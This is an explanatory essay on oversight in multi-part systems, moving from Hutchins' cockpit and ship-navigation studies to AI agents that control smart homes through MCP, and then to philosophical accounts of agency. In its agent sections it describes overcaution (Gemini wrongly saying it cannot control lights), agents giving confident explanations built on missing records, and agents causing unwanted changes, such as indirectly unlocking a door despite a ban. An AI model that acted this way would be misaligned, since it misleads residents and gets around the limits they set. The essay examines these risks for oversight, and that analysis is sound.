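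| Extend the slats and flaps | In the pointer and markers, then in the spoken setting | A call at the wrong speed, which the second pilot can question before moving the handle |
| Cross-check on the final approach | On the card and both dials, and in the spoken replies | A marker that a pilot forgot or set wrongly |
| Call out the speed | In the pointer and orange marker, then in speech | An aircraft flying too fast or too slowly |

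Once the markers are in place, the pilots no longer have to recall 227 or even read it from the dial. They only have to see whether a pointer is close to a marker, which is easier. Hutchins therefore rejects the usual description of the markers as memory aids. In his view the cockpit as a whole remembers, because the crew creates a record that lasts and guides what they do later. A marker is also much less likely to lose its value than a busy pilot is to forget it.

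A check can catch an error only if it draws on something the error hasn't already affected, so the checks in the table aren't equally good at catching every error. Suppose the second pilot picks the card for 112,000 pounds by mistake. All the speeds would be too low for the aircraft's real weight, but the spoken numbers, the two dials and the final cross-check would all agree. Only a comparison with the weight display would expose the error, unless a pilot sensed that the speeds were low. That comparison is easy because pilots normally post the card a few inches below the display. The flying pilot can also copy the markers from the other pilot's dial, and comparing the two dials later then wouldn't reveal any error in them.

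Designers sometimes provide a check by accident. The base of the orange marker is about 10 knots wide, so if the pointer touches any part of the marker, the pilot can tell that the speed is within 5 knots of the target. An engineer who had written the specifications for the dial in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specifications didn't give a width for the base. The engineers had drawn it wide enough to find easily and narrow enough not to hide two large marks on the scale. They didn't know that the width also provided a check, so a later redesign could easily have removed it.

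Hollan and colleagues report that when manufacturers replaced the round airspeed dial with a digital strip called an airspeed tape, they inadvertently removed the features that pilots used. Boeing's 737-700 went back to the old dial, drawn on a screen. Improvements in a home could also remove useful cues. A quieter heat pump is an improvement, but a household may have relied on the old one's hum to know that the heating was running.

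### A position every three minutes

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) studies the navigation team of a US Navy ship as a system. One person usually navigates on the open sea. Near a port, the calculations can become too much for one person, so a team takes over.

Charles Bazerman's part of Keller and Bazerman (1996), *Review Symposium*, describes how up to ten people find a ship's position, usually every three minutes. At a signal over the intercom, two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a device that shows each landmark's compass bearing. They report the bearings to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship lies in the small triangle where the three lines cross. Meanwhile, another member of the team measures the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant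 supervise, but nobody is aware of everything happening at any one moment. The team periodically compares the result with radar, satellite and other readings.

Two lines would be enough to give a position, but they would cross at a point even if one was wrong. If a landmark is 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) away, an error of 5 degrees in its bearing moves the line by about 320 metres at the ship. With a third line, such an error shows up as a large triangle. The plotter can't tell from the triangle which bearing is wrong, but has a reason to ask. Repeating the bearings also limits how long a mistake can last. A ship moving at 10 knots covers half a nautical mile, or about 930 metres, before the next set.

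Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed navigation teams at work on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. Someone in the team detected and corrected virtually all of these errors, so an outsider who saw only the final positions wouldn't have suspected how many there were. Seifert and Hutchins list four things that detection requires:

- Access to the error, or to some sign of it.
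- Knowledge of how the task works or what the result should be.
- Attention to what is happening.
- A perspective from which the error stands out.

An observer who misreads a bearing of 027 as 072 may not notice, because observers only pass on the digits. The plotter, who has to turn the digits into a direction, will see a line far from the ship's expected position. Seifert and Hutchins suggest also giving observers a display of the full compass circle, so that they think about directions and catch more of their own mistakes.

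Knowledge overlaps on these ships because navigators start by taking bearings and later move on to recording and plotting, so the people who receive a bad bearing have all taken bearings themselves. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this. The overlap helps people explain errors as well as find them. In one case the ship was due west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 16:00. The novice marked a point four hours' travel from the harbour. If the ship had been one hour out at noon, it would have reached that point at 15:00 and got home at 19:00. The right answer would have been to go west for another hour and a half. A more experienced colleague saw the mark and pointed out the mistake at once. According to Seifert and Hutchins, an expert in that position can recognise that the novice has solved a more familiar problem,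 and can use this to explain the right method.

Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the team but does none of its calculations. If the evaluator also did calculations, the team might make fewer errors, but it would probably catch fewer of those it made. *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a forum post by someone who saw the procedure on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987, adds that a separate team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time. This gave the ship a second estimate of its position and a backup in case of fog.

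Not everyone aboard has such a view. While studying a ship's engine crew, Hutchins counted 61 engine and helm commands in the 75 minutes before the ship docked. A chief boiler technician told him that in 21 years on Navy ships he had never been on deck when a ship arrived or left. The engine crew could carry out each command correctly but had no way to tell whether it made sense. Similarly, the heat pump in the cold house had no way to check whether the tariff service's block made sense.

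Teams can also change how they divide the work. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) analyses what happened when an important navigation instrument failed while a large ship was entering harbour. The team tried various ways of sharing the extra calculation, rather chaotically, before settling into a stable new arrangement. It looked like something a good designer would have chosen, but parts of it, especially the division of the mental work, had arisen without anyone reflecting on them. The thermostat and the tariff service in the cold house could not adjust this way because neither could take over any part of the other's job.

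It is hard to say how much each of these arrangements contributed. All the teams that Seifert and Hutchins observed worked satisfactorily, so they had no failing team for comparison. They could often trace an error to the person who caught it, which makes their explanation credible but doesn't show how many errors would have got through without the third line or the evaluator.

### What oversight needs, and what the house lacks

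Both studies suggest that people can oversee a system with many parts more easily when they can see its state, their checks don't all depend on the same information, their knowledge of one another's work overlaps, and someone has the job of watching. The house with the cold bedroom meets almost none of these conditions.

**Shared visible state.** The card in the cockpit shows both pilots the speeds and the weight that produced them. In the house, the target is on the thermostat, the block is in a timetable, and the bedroom's temperature isn't displayed anywhere. The thermostat also lowers its own target, whereas a speed marker stays where the pilot put it. Suppose the house had a bedroom sensor and, like the cockpit's speed callout, an alarm that sounded when the bedroom was 1 °C below the target. Measured against the resident's original target of 20 °C, the alarm would sound at 17:30. But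 if the resident had slept until 19:00, an alarm measured against the thermostat's lowered target of 16 °C would never have sounded, because the bedroom only just reached 16 °C when the block ended.

Hutchins also tried to improve what pilots can see. His project page *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* describes a 1994 prototype that put the controls of an aircraft's automatic flight systems in one place and displayed what those systems were doing and would do next. In a NASA simulator, his group compared it with the Boeing 747-400's controls. An aircraft's manufacturer can arrange for the cockpit to receive the necessary data, but in the house separate companies hold the data.

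**Independent checks.** The thermostat relied on one motion sensor. On the figures that Kane and Sharma cite, an estimated 41 percent of the sensor's reports of an empty house would be wrong. If a second sensor had the same detection rates and fully independent errors, someone would still be home an estimated 32 percent of the times that both detected nobody. A second sensor in the hallway would help even less, because both would miss a person asleep in the bedroom. A sensor in the bed would be a much better check, but more intrusive.

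Checking the heating itself would be easier. The thermostat called for heat at 17:30, when the bedroom was at 19 °C. At the rate that *TAPFixer* assumes for a heated room, the bedroom would have reached 19.75 to 20 °C by 17:45, but it had cooled to 18.5 °C. A program with a sensor in the bedroom could have detected within those 15 minutes that the heating wasn't responding, even without access to the tariff service's timetable. Like a plotter with a large triangle, the program couldn't have determined from the temperatures alone whether the heat pump was broken or blocked, but it could have told the resident that turning the thermostat up wouldn't help.

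**Overlapping knowledge.** A plotter can often guess how an observer went wrong because plotters used to be observers. Hardly any residents have managed an electricity grid, and the people who schedule the block don't know when a particular household naps. The resident who turns the thermostat up to 23 °C makes an understandable mistake, much like the novice navigator's, but has no experienced colleague to explain it.

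**Assigned roles.** The second pilot has to call out deviations in speed, and the ship's evaluator has to look for errors. In the house, the thermostat's maker may monitor its thermostats and the grid operator monitors the load on its network, but neither has the job of checking whether the bedroom is warm. Giving the resident that job wouldn't be enough, because the resident may be asleep and lacks the authority that goes with such a role on a ship or aircraft. The pilot flying can reduce the power after hearing "five knots fast", but the resident can't lift the block even when told "bedroom at 18 degrees".

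Sharing more information can also weaken the checks. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins simulated groups of simple neural networks that exchanged information, and concluded that more communication is not always better. A person who has already heard an answer may check it less carefully. The same could apply to devices. Suppose the thermostat concluded from a hallway sensor that the house was empty, and the lights and alarm system acted on that conclusion without checking it. A resident looking at an app would see three devices in agreement, even though they all relied on the same sensor.

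### Cognition or coordination?

Graham Button, then at Xerox's research centre in Europe, admired Hutchins's description of life on the bridge but not his theory. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, argues that removing all the talk of cognition and computation would not weaken the account of what the navigators do. Sociologists had long studied how people with different roles coordinate their work, and Button doubts that calling a team a computational machine explains anything more.

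The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make a related objection to the theory of the extended mind, under which a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. They argue that a tool can be closely connected with someone's thinking without being part of it. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper get their meaning only from how people use them. By this standard, the pilots do the remembering and computing, and the speed card is a tool they use.

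Hollan and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by defining cognition by what a process does. Whether the process happens in one brain or between several people doesn't determine whether it counts as cognitive. Hutchins also points out that accounts of the extended mind usually begin with a brain that recruits outside resources, but those resources can also influence the brain, as when practice with a tool shapes how someone thinks.

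For oversight, it matters little who is right about the word. The wrong card would mislead both pilots whether the cockpit remembers or only the pilots do, and the four conditions also make sense in Button's plainer language. The theory is still useful because it prompts researchers to ask where each piece of information is stored and what happens when it changes form. Those questions led Hutchins to notice that the width of the orange marker served as a check, which neither the manual nor the engineers' specifications mentioned.

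A more serious difficulty for device networks is where to draw the system's boundary. A cockpit has walls and a list of crew members who all want to land safely. In the cold house, the system worked as designed if it included only the thermostat and the hallway. The problem appears only when the boundary also takes in the bedroom and the tariff service, and it could be extended to the power stations and the regulator. Hollan and colleagues advise including whatever works together in a process, but this is of limited help when the parts affect one another without working together. Whether such a collection has a goal of its own is a separate question.

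### Can anyone still be responsible?

If the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, it may seem that no pilot is to blame when the speeds are forgotten. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who contributed to the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, came close to welcoming that conclusion. He thought that, on Hutchins's account, it makes no sense for any one sailor to say "I compute". He also warned that psychologists wouldn't easily give up the individual mind, because they need somewhere to locate consciousness and responsibility.

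The crews that Hutchins studied divide responsibility in great detail. In the cockpit, the captain says "Set on the left and cross-checked", and the first officer says the same for the right. If a speed marker turns out to be wrong, an investigator can ask who set it, who confirmed it and whether either of them could have seen the mistake. This gives a fuller answer than blaming the last person to touch the controls. It can also be fairer, since nobody can reasonably blame a ship's engine crew for missing a hazard visible only from the bridge.

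The worry is more justified where nobody has assigned roles. Seifert and Hutchins observed that each navigator seemed to take responsibility for every part of the work they could contribute to. In a group without clear duties, the same attitude might lead each person to assume someone else had checked. A company could also use the language of systems as an excuse, saying only that the cold bedroom "emerged" from an interaction. To prevent this, an analysis of the whole system has to end by naming those who had the information and the power to act. For the cold bedroom, they would include the thermostat's maker and whoever set the terms of the block.

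### Crews and households

Pilots train for years and follow procedures set by regulators and airlines. Sailors also work under military discipline, though Bazerman doubts that discipline alone explains their commitment, since similar teams navigate merchant ships and yachts. A household has no such training, procedures or discipline. Its members come and go, they may disagree about how warm the house should be, and few would agree to read a heating checklist aloud every evening.

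Still, the navigators succeed even though the Navy keeps replacing experienced people with beginners. Beginners learn on the job and make many mistakes, but the team works because others are in a position to notice those mistakes. Households have similar habits on a small scale. The neighbour's knock and the alarm clock that Tolmie and colleagues described worked as signals because people knew one another's routines, much as the plotter knows the observer's job.

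This suggests that designers should copy how the information is arranged, but not expect residents to perform the drills that professionals do. For example, a thermostat that lowers its target could show the old target beside the new one. Devices could make the routine checks, such as whether a room warms up after a call for heat, because people at home won't do this every three minutes. The speed markers also show why it helps to do the work early. For the resident, that would mean checking for a block before lying down rather than at 17:30, half awake in a cold hallway.

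## Should one AI agent speak for all the devices?

Few people would check for a heating block before every nap, but a coordinating agent could do it for them. The resident would only have to say "I'm going to lie down for a while". The agent would then also know that somebody was at home and in bed, which the hallway sensor missed. Rogers doubted that computers could work out such things from sensors, and an agent has less need to do so if people can talk to it.

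The case for an agent is just as strong after something has gone wrong. To find out why the bedroom is cold, the resident would have to work out which records mattered and gather them from separate companies. An agent with access to the same records could put the events in order, whichever company made the devices, and answer in a sentence. It could then try to correct the problem in the same conversation, and the resident could tell it to stop. The resident wouldn't have to learn how to write a rule. Many households could use this help. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 21 connected devices per US household in 2025.

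Companies already sell assistants that do part of this job. According to Google's release notes (2026), users can ask its home assistant, Gemini, "What happened while I was at work today?" and get a summary of events in the home.

### From a request to a command

A language model produces text, and other software has to turn some of that text into commands. Suppose the resident asks an agent to keep the bedroom at 20 °C during a nap. The agent would work through these steps:

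1. The software around the model gives it a description of each available tool. One tool might read a sensor. Another might set a thermostat's target, if the model supplies a device and a temperature.
2. The software puts the state of the home, and any history that the request calls for, into the model's context, which is the text the model works from.
3. The model writes a plan, such as reading the bedroom's temperature, looking for anything that is due to lower it, and then setting the target.
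4. The model writes each command in the format that the tool requires, and the software sends it.
5. The software returns the result to the model, which can check whether the command worked.

The agent has to check whether a command had the intended effect, as well as whether the device accepted it. A thermostat can accept a target of 20 °C while the room keeps getting colder, so the agent should read the temperature again after 15 minutes.

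Yu and colleagues built an agent called IoTGPT that plans in stages. It splits "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a lamp. It then turns each subtask into commands with blanks for details like the temperature, and fills the blanks from what it has learned about the user. The user reviews the whole proposal once before anything runs. IoTGPT also stores the subtasks for reuse, because calling the model repeatedly is slow. One earlier agent took up to 151 seconds to process a simple instruction.

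Yu and colleagues report success rates up to 85 percent higher than those of earlier agents. In their user study, 15 participants found IoTGPT less mentally demanding and easier to use than existing approaches. That is a small group, and the lower workload is ambiguous for oversight because it could mean that people found the agent easy to control or that they left more of the decisions to it.

### A common connection

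Without a shared standard, programmers would have to connect every agent to every home platform separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is such a standard. A company that wants agents to use its system runs an MCP server. Google's *MCP Reference* explains that these servers connect AI applications to outside systems and translate the responses into a format the application can read. When an agent sends a "tools/list" request, the server returns the specifications of all its tools, as Google's example shows. The model picks a tool, the agent's software sends the call, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

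A home can be at either end of this connection. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes how an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT can control the house. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* describes the reverse, where the home's own agent uses another company's tools with the owner's permission. A tariff company could run a server with a tool that returns tonight's block times, and the agent in the cold house could call it. But MCP only standardises the connection and doesn't require the tariff company to offer such a tool or include an override in it.

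An agent may also miss changes in the home. MCP allows notifications, which are messages a server sends without waiting for a request, but Home Assistant's server doesn't support them, so an agent connected to it has to check for changes. Unless its software makes it check the bedroom temperature regularly, it won't detect that the room is getting cold until the resident complains.

### Google Home opens to outside agents

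*Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google opened early access to its own server, Home MCP, on 16 September 2026. Google says any agent that can call MCP tools can now work with all the devices and event history in the Google Home system. One early tester's agent used the history to count the household's loads of laundry in a week. Another summarised what the children did after school, using several cameras.

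Few households can use it for now. Google offers it in English to US subscribers on its Advanced plan, which costs $20 a month. Constantin describes how subscribers also have to create a project on Google's cloud platform and set up the sign-in process themselves. Google suggests asking the agent to configure it.

Home MCP limits how often an agent can make requests and prohibits sensitive actions such as unlocking doors. The ban makes sense because a mistake with a door may be impossible to undo. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns more generally that agents using MCP can make non-reversible changes. Even with Home MCP's restrictions, Google warns that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior", depending on the agent.

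However, the ban applies to a command, and a network of devices can produce the same effect without that command. In the flat that Marghalani and colleagues described, a robot vacuum drives past a motion sensor, which triggers existing rules that unlock the front door. An agent that started the vacuum only to clean the hall would have obeyed the ban and still caused the door to unlock.

Home Assistant leaves the owner to set more of the limits. By default, an agent signed in with an administrator's account can read every log and perform any action. The owner can restrict it to chosen devices or make the connection read-only. But the read-only setting applies only to the main web address, not to the separate addresses that Home Assistant provides for each set of tools. An owner who gave the agent one of those addresses could wrongly believe that it can't make changes.

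Owners can at least see which controls they have given an agent. When a journalist at Android Authority connected Claude to Home Assistant, the settings listed the controls Claude had received, including ones for switching devices on and off, adjusting the climate and sending notifications. According to Home Assistant, Claude also asks for permission before it calls any tool. The owner can therefore stop each action, but a request that takes five calls could produce five permission prompts. With IoTGPT, people review the plan only once, which is less work, but they have to understand all of it at once.

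### How well agents do in simulated homes

*SMH-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can run a simulated home. Researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities had OpenAI's GPT-5 write tasks for homes with up to 135 devices. They checked the tasks with the simulator and by hand, then tested 13 models on the final 1,100. In one version of the test, the model gets a summary of the whole home and responds in one go. In the other, it starts with little more than lists of rooms and devices and has to look up the rest, as a real agent would. The table gives the success rates in the second version for the three models with the highest averages: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

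| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single command | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Commands to several devices | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Ambiguous requests | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Setting up automations | 64.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% |
| Requests that build on earlier ones | 88.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Using remembered preferences | 86.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
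| Questions about the home's state | 88.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| All tasks | 85.2% | 84.1% | 79.6% |

The ambiguous requests include remarks like "the dining room feels like a steamer", to which the agent should respond by taking a suitable cooling action or asking a question. Looking things up helps the agent most with these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 61.3 percent of them right when it had to respond in one go.

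Automations are the weakest category. In a typical task, the model must write a rule that turns on the hallway and staircase lights at a certain brightness when sensors detect motion. To pass, the rule must run under the same conditions as the reference rule and have the same effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the full summary had the best score in either version, 70.7 percent.

A faulty rule is also harder to catch than a faulty command. If the agent turns on the wrong lamp, the resident sees it right away and can object. A bad rule may do nothing for weeks and then run when nobody remembers asking for it. Rules can also run without the agent. IoTGPT, for instance, installs its rules on Samsung's home platform, which runs them whenever their conditions are met. An agent that writes rules therefore makes the network larger. About a third of the rules in this test were wrong, even with the better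 models.

It is also harder to predict when some new rules will take effect. Since May 2026, Google has let owners describe an event in words, such as "Car door left open", and Gemini starts the automation when it judges from a camera's pictures that the event has happened. The owner can read the rule but can't be sure what Gemini will count as open.

The simulator also fails a command task if the agent changes a device nobody asked it to change, so the command scores already account for unwanted side effects. It isn't possible to tell how common these were, because the error analysis covers one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and none of its six error types is about unwanted changes.

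Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse in larger homes. With the full summary, its success rate fell from 95.3 percent in the simplest homes to 83.8 percent in the most complex one. Both figures are above its overall average of 83.5 percent with the full summary, so they probably cover only some of the tasks. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better, but the results are relevant to products in use because Google moved its home assistant to Gemini 3.1 in May.

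For the cold bedroom, the test's bigger limitation is that its questions cover the home's current state, such as which devices are on, but not what caused it. The simulator also carries out every valid command. No outside company can block a heat pump there, so an agent never has to find out why a correct setting had no effect.

Two other benchmarks from 2026, SimuHome and SmartBench, come a little closer. SimuHome has 600 tasks and, according to *SMH-Bench*, simulates the passage of time. *SMH-Bench* describes SmartBench as a test of anomalies and safety. One such anomaly is a room that cools while its thermostat calls for heat.

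### When something has failed

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested how well agents handle failures. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to write 50 cases, including cloud outages, disagreeing sensors and automations that stop halfway. They checked each case by hand and kept 25 for the test. The highest score was 48.6 percent, plus or minus 10 points.

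They conclude that agents that act step by step and look at each result handle failures better than models that respond in one go, but their numbers don't support this. Averaged over the six models, the untrained one-go approach scored 43.4 percent. The first step-by-step method scored 43.5 percent, and the second, in which the model also criticises its own work, scored 42.3 percent. With 25 cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, so the low scores may be out of date. But residents most need an agent's help when something in the home is faulty, and there is little evidence yet that agents are good at dealing with faults.

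The same paper shows how much results depend on the scoring method. It also uses HomeBench, a set of about 175,000 test cases from 2025. The hardest group mixes instructions that the home can carry out with others that it can't, and the best model originally succeeded on only 38 percent of these cases. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez report a score of 89.9 percent for an xAI model on 250 cases from that group.

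Part of the difference comes from the measure, an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's commands that were right with the share of the necessary commands that it sent. Suppose a request needs four commands, and the agent sends all four plus one that nobody wanted. Four of its five commands are right and none is missing, so it scores 89 percent. A test that allows no unwanted changes would score it zero, which would be closer to the resident's own judgment if the extra command turned off the heating.

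### The cold bedroom with an agent

Suppose the house has a coordinating agent and a temperature sensor in the bedroom. The resident goes to bed at 15:00 without telling the agent, wakes at 17:30 and asks why it is cold. How the agent can help depends on its access to the tariff service.

Without access, the agent finds only that the thermostat changed its target temperature at 17:00 and 17:30. It might reply that the thermostat had treated the house as empty, that the heating is on again, and that the room will be warm in 15 to 20 minutes. The thermostat did treat the house as empty, but that doesn't explain the cold, because the heat pump would have been blocked anyway. The prediction is also wrong, as the bedroom has cooled to 18.5 °C by 17:45.

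An agent that checks its results would notice that the heating isn't responding. But with only a bedroom sensor to go by, no program could tell whether the grid operator had blocked the heat pump or the pump had broken down. The agent might mistake a block for a breakdown and call a technician. It might find the grid operator's published timetable online, which would make a block the more likely explanation but wouldn't confirm that this heat pump was blocked tonight.

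If the agent can read the timetable, it can explain the block at 17:30 and predict that the bedroom won't be back at 20 °C until after 20:00. The resident can then fetch a blanket and leave the thermostat alone, but the room gets just as cold.

Reading the timetable earlier helps more, provided the agent knows that someone is at home. If at 15:00 the resident mentions the nap, the agent can start heating by 16:20 and have the bedroom at 22 °C when the block begins. To keep the room at 20 °C or above until 19:00, the agent would have to heat it to 24 °C, which is uncomfortably warm for most sleepers.

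| Access to the tariff service | The most useful thing the agent can do | Bedroom at 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Report at 17:45 that the heating isn't responding | 16 °C |
| Can read the timetable, from 17:30 | Explain the block and predict when the room will be warm | 16 °C |
| Can read the timetable, from 15:00 | Heat the bedroom to 22 °C before the block | 18 °C |
| Can lift the block at 17:30 | Restart the heating | 20 °C |

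Once the resident has woken up, the agent can correct the problem only if it has permission to lift the block. With that permission, the bedroom would be back at 20 °C by 17:50. To keep the room at 20 °C throughout, the agent would have had to lift the block at 17:00 and also stop the thermostat from lowering its target, because either the block or the lower target alone would have turned the heating off.

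The grid operator has a reason to refuse, because if every household's agent lifted the block at half past five on a cold evening, the block would no longer protect the network. The operator might instead allow each household a few overrides a winter, or charge for them. An agent could work within either arrangement but couldn't set it up itself.

### What stays outside the agent's control

Adding an agent doesn't remove the older rules. The thermostat's learned schedule keeps running, the manufacturer keeps updating its software, and the tariff service keeps its timetable. If the agent sets the target to 20 °C at 15:00, the thermostat's own rule can still lower it at 17:00.

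An advocate could reply that the owner should move all the rules to a single hub, where the agent can read them and switch them off. That would work for rules the owner wrote, and it might work for the thermostat's schedule if the maker lets people turn it off, but it wouldn't work for the grid operator's block. Even an agent that could read every rule would have to work out how the rules interact, and researchers have built formal checking tools for that problem.

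The agent's explanations may also be wrong. A language model can fluently explain why the bedroom was cold from whatever records it has, and it may sound just as confident when the important record is missing. Models can also be wrong about their own abilities. In May 2026, Google announced that it had reduced how often Gemini mistakenly said it couldn't do something it could, such as controlling lights.

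People guess too, and the resident who thinks the heat pump has broken down is no closer to the truth. But an agent can check its explanation against the temperature record more quickly than the resident can. A better answer at 17:45 would be: "The thermostat has been calling for heat since 17:30, but the bedroom is still cooling. I can't see whether the heat pump is blocked." The resident would then know to check the heat pump next. Designers could require agents to name the devices and services whose records they couldn't read.

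Putting every device behind one entry point also lets a single fault, outage or misused account affect the whole home. Wall switches that work without the agent and limits like Google's reduce the possible damage, but they don't settle who is liable when the agent still causes harm.

Members of a household may also use different agents. Suppose one partner tells an agent to keep the heating bill down, and the other tells a second agent to keep the baby's room warm. The first agent sets the thermostat to 18 °C, the second raises it to 21 °C, and they could keep reversing each other all night, though each is doing what its user asked. Limiting the number of requests would slow this down but wouldn't resolve the disagreement over which temperature is right.

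A household can avoid this by sharing one agent, as it does with Google's assistant. When someone opts in, Google makes the assistant available to everyone in the home and on all eligible devices, including those added later. One person's choice can therefore change how everyone interacts with the house, and according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a home that has switched can't go back to the older Google Assistant.

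The partners would still disagree about the temperature, and the shared agent would have to choose between them. It might follow the latest request, the account holder, or whoever has talked to it most. IoTGPT, for example, can learn that "cool" means 22 °C to its user and then apply that preference to other devices. In a shared home, the partner who rarely speaks to the agent could end up living at the other's preferred temperature, even though neither of them decided on that.

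## Does the network have a goal, and whose is it?

When a house keeps settling at a temperature nobody chose, its residents may start to say that the house wants to save money. People talk about cars, companies and countries in the same way. This often helps them predict what will happen next, but it can also lead them to look for a decision that nobody made.

*The Intentional Stance* (1987), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes three ways to predict behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from materials and forces. Someone taking the design stance expects a thing to do what its designers built it to do. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what the thing would believe and want if it were rational, and expects it to act accordingly. An example of an intentional-stance prediction is "The thermostat thinks the house is empty and wants to save energy, so it will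 turn the heating down", which comes true at 17:00 in the house with the cold bedroom.

For Dennett, a system has goals if this method predicts its behaviour reliably. The design stance works better for a simple thermostat because it also predicts the exact delay of two hours without movement. But the thermostat and the tariff service have no common design, so the design stance is less useful for predicting what they will do together.

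### Four conditions for being an agent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take up Dennett's puzzle of what principle could make a thermostat an agent but not a rock rolling down a hill. They start from the conditions that an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these four conditions without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call a set of such choices a frame.

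The boundary is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. A thermostat's boundary might include only the box on the wall, or also the hallway sensor and the company servers that work out the schedule. The thermostat received a misleading report at 17:00 if the boundary is narrow, but made a mistake itself if the boundary is wide.

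A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Whether the thermostat is the source of its lower target depends on which causes the observer considers. If they include the engineer who chose the two-hour delay, the engineer looks like the source.

Once someone has fixed the system's boundary and the list of causes to consider, an action can come from within the system to a greater or lesser degree. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated agents for 30,000 generations. Each agent had at most eight elements, which were either on or off, and had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. In agents that evolved with one sensor instead of two, a larger share of movements was caused directly by internal elements rather than by what the agents sensed. By the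 same reasoning, a thermostat following a learned schedule acts more from within than a lamp switched on by a motion sensor.

The condition about goals is the hardest to pin down, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, a goal that assigns every outcome the same value makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with whatever the system does.

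Whether a system has adapted also depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat that turns on the heater when the room gets cold changes its output in response to its input, but it follows the same rule as always, so an observer interested in learning would say it hasn't adapted.

### Relative to a purpose

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is stronger than their argument requires. A train passenger's speed depends on whether someone measures it against the train or the track, but each measurement has a correct answer. A passenger who wants to know how soon they will reach the dining car has good reason to measure against the train. Similarly, a technician looking for a faulty part should draw a boundary around each device, while a resident who wants to prevent more cold evenings should draw one that includes whoever can change the rules. Abel and colleagues themselves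 mention predictive usefulness as a possible way to choose a frame.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system. A mouse that runs towards cheese may be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each description may predict its movements equally well. The goal may also lie partly outside the mouse, which might look only for something yellow and still end up with cheese. Similarly, a thermostat meant to keep people comfortable detects movement in a hallway, not whether a person in bed is comfortable.

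Looking inside the system may not show what goal it has, if any. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Better ones might succeed, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede, but the result is a reason not to expect to find a device's goal by examining its software.

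Several goals can fit, but not every goal does. The table compares four possible goals for the devices in the cold house with what happened that evening.

| Supposed goal | 17:00: thermostat lowers its target | 17:30: thermostat calls for heat | 19:00: heat pump starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save energy | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Keep the bedroom cold | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
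| Keep the resident comfortable | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Use no power at peak hours | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |

A single goal could fit everything the network does if it were complicated enough, such as "save energy when the hallway has been still for two hours, otherwise provide warmth, but never between 17:00 and 19:00." But that goal only repeats the rules, so it wouldn't help someone who had read them predict anything more.

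Behaviour on one evening is also weak evidence, because a system can produce a useful result by accident. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because it treats behaviour as the mark of agency, whatever process produced it. A stronger test would be to change something and see whether the system responds.

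### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose such a test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

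They make this precise with causal graphs, which have a node for each quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects another. An arrow from a heater to a room's temperature means that switching the heater by hand, with everything else held fixed, would change the temperature.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. The graph has three nodes in a row, for the mouse's choice, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, compared with 30 percent if it chooses left.

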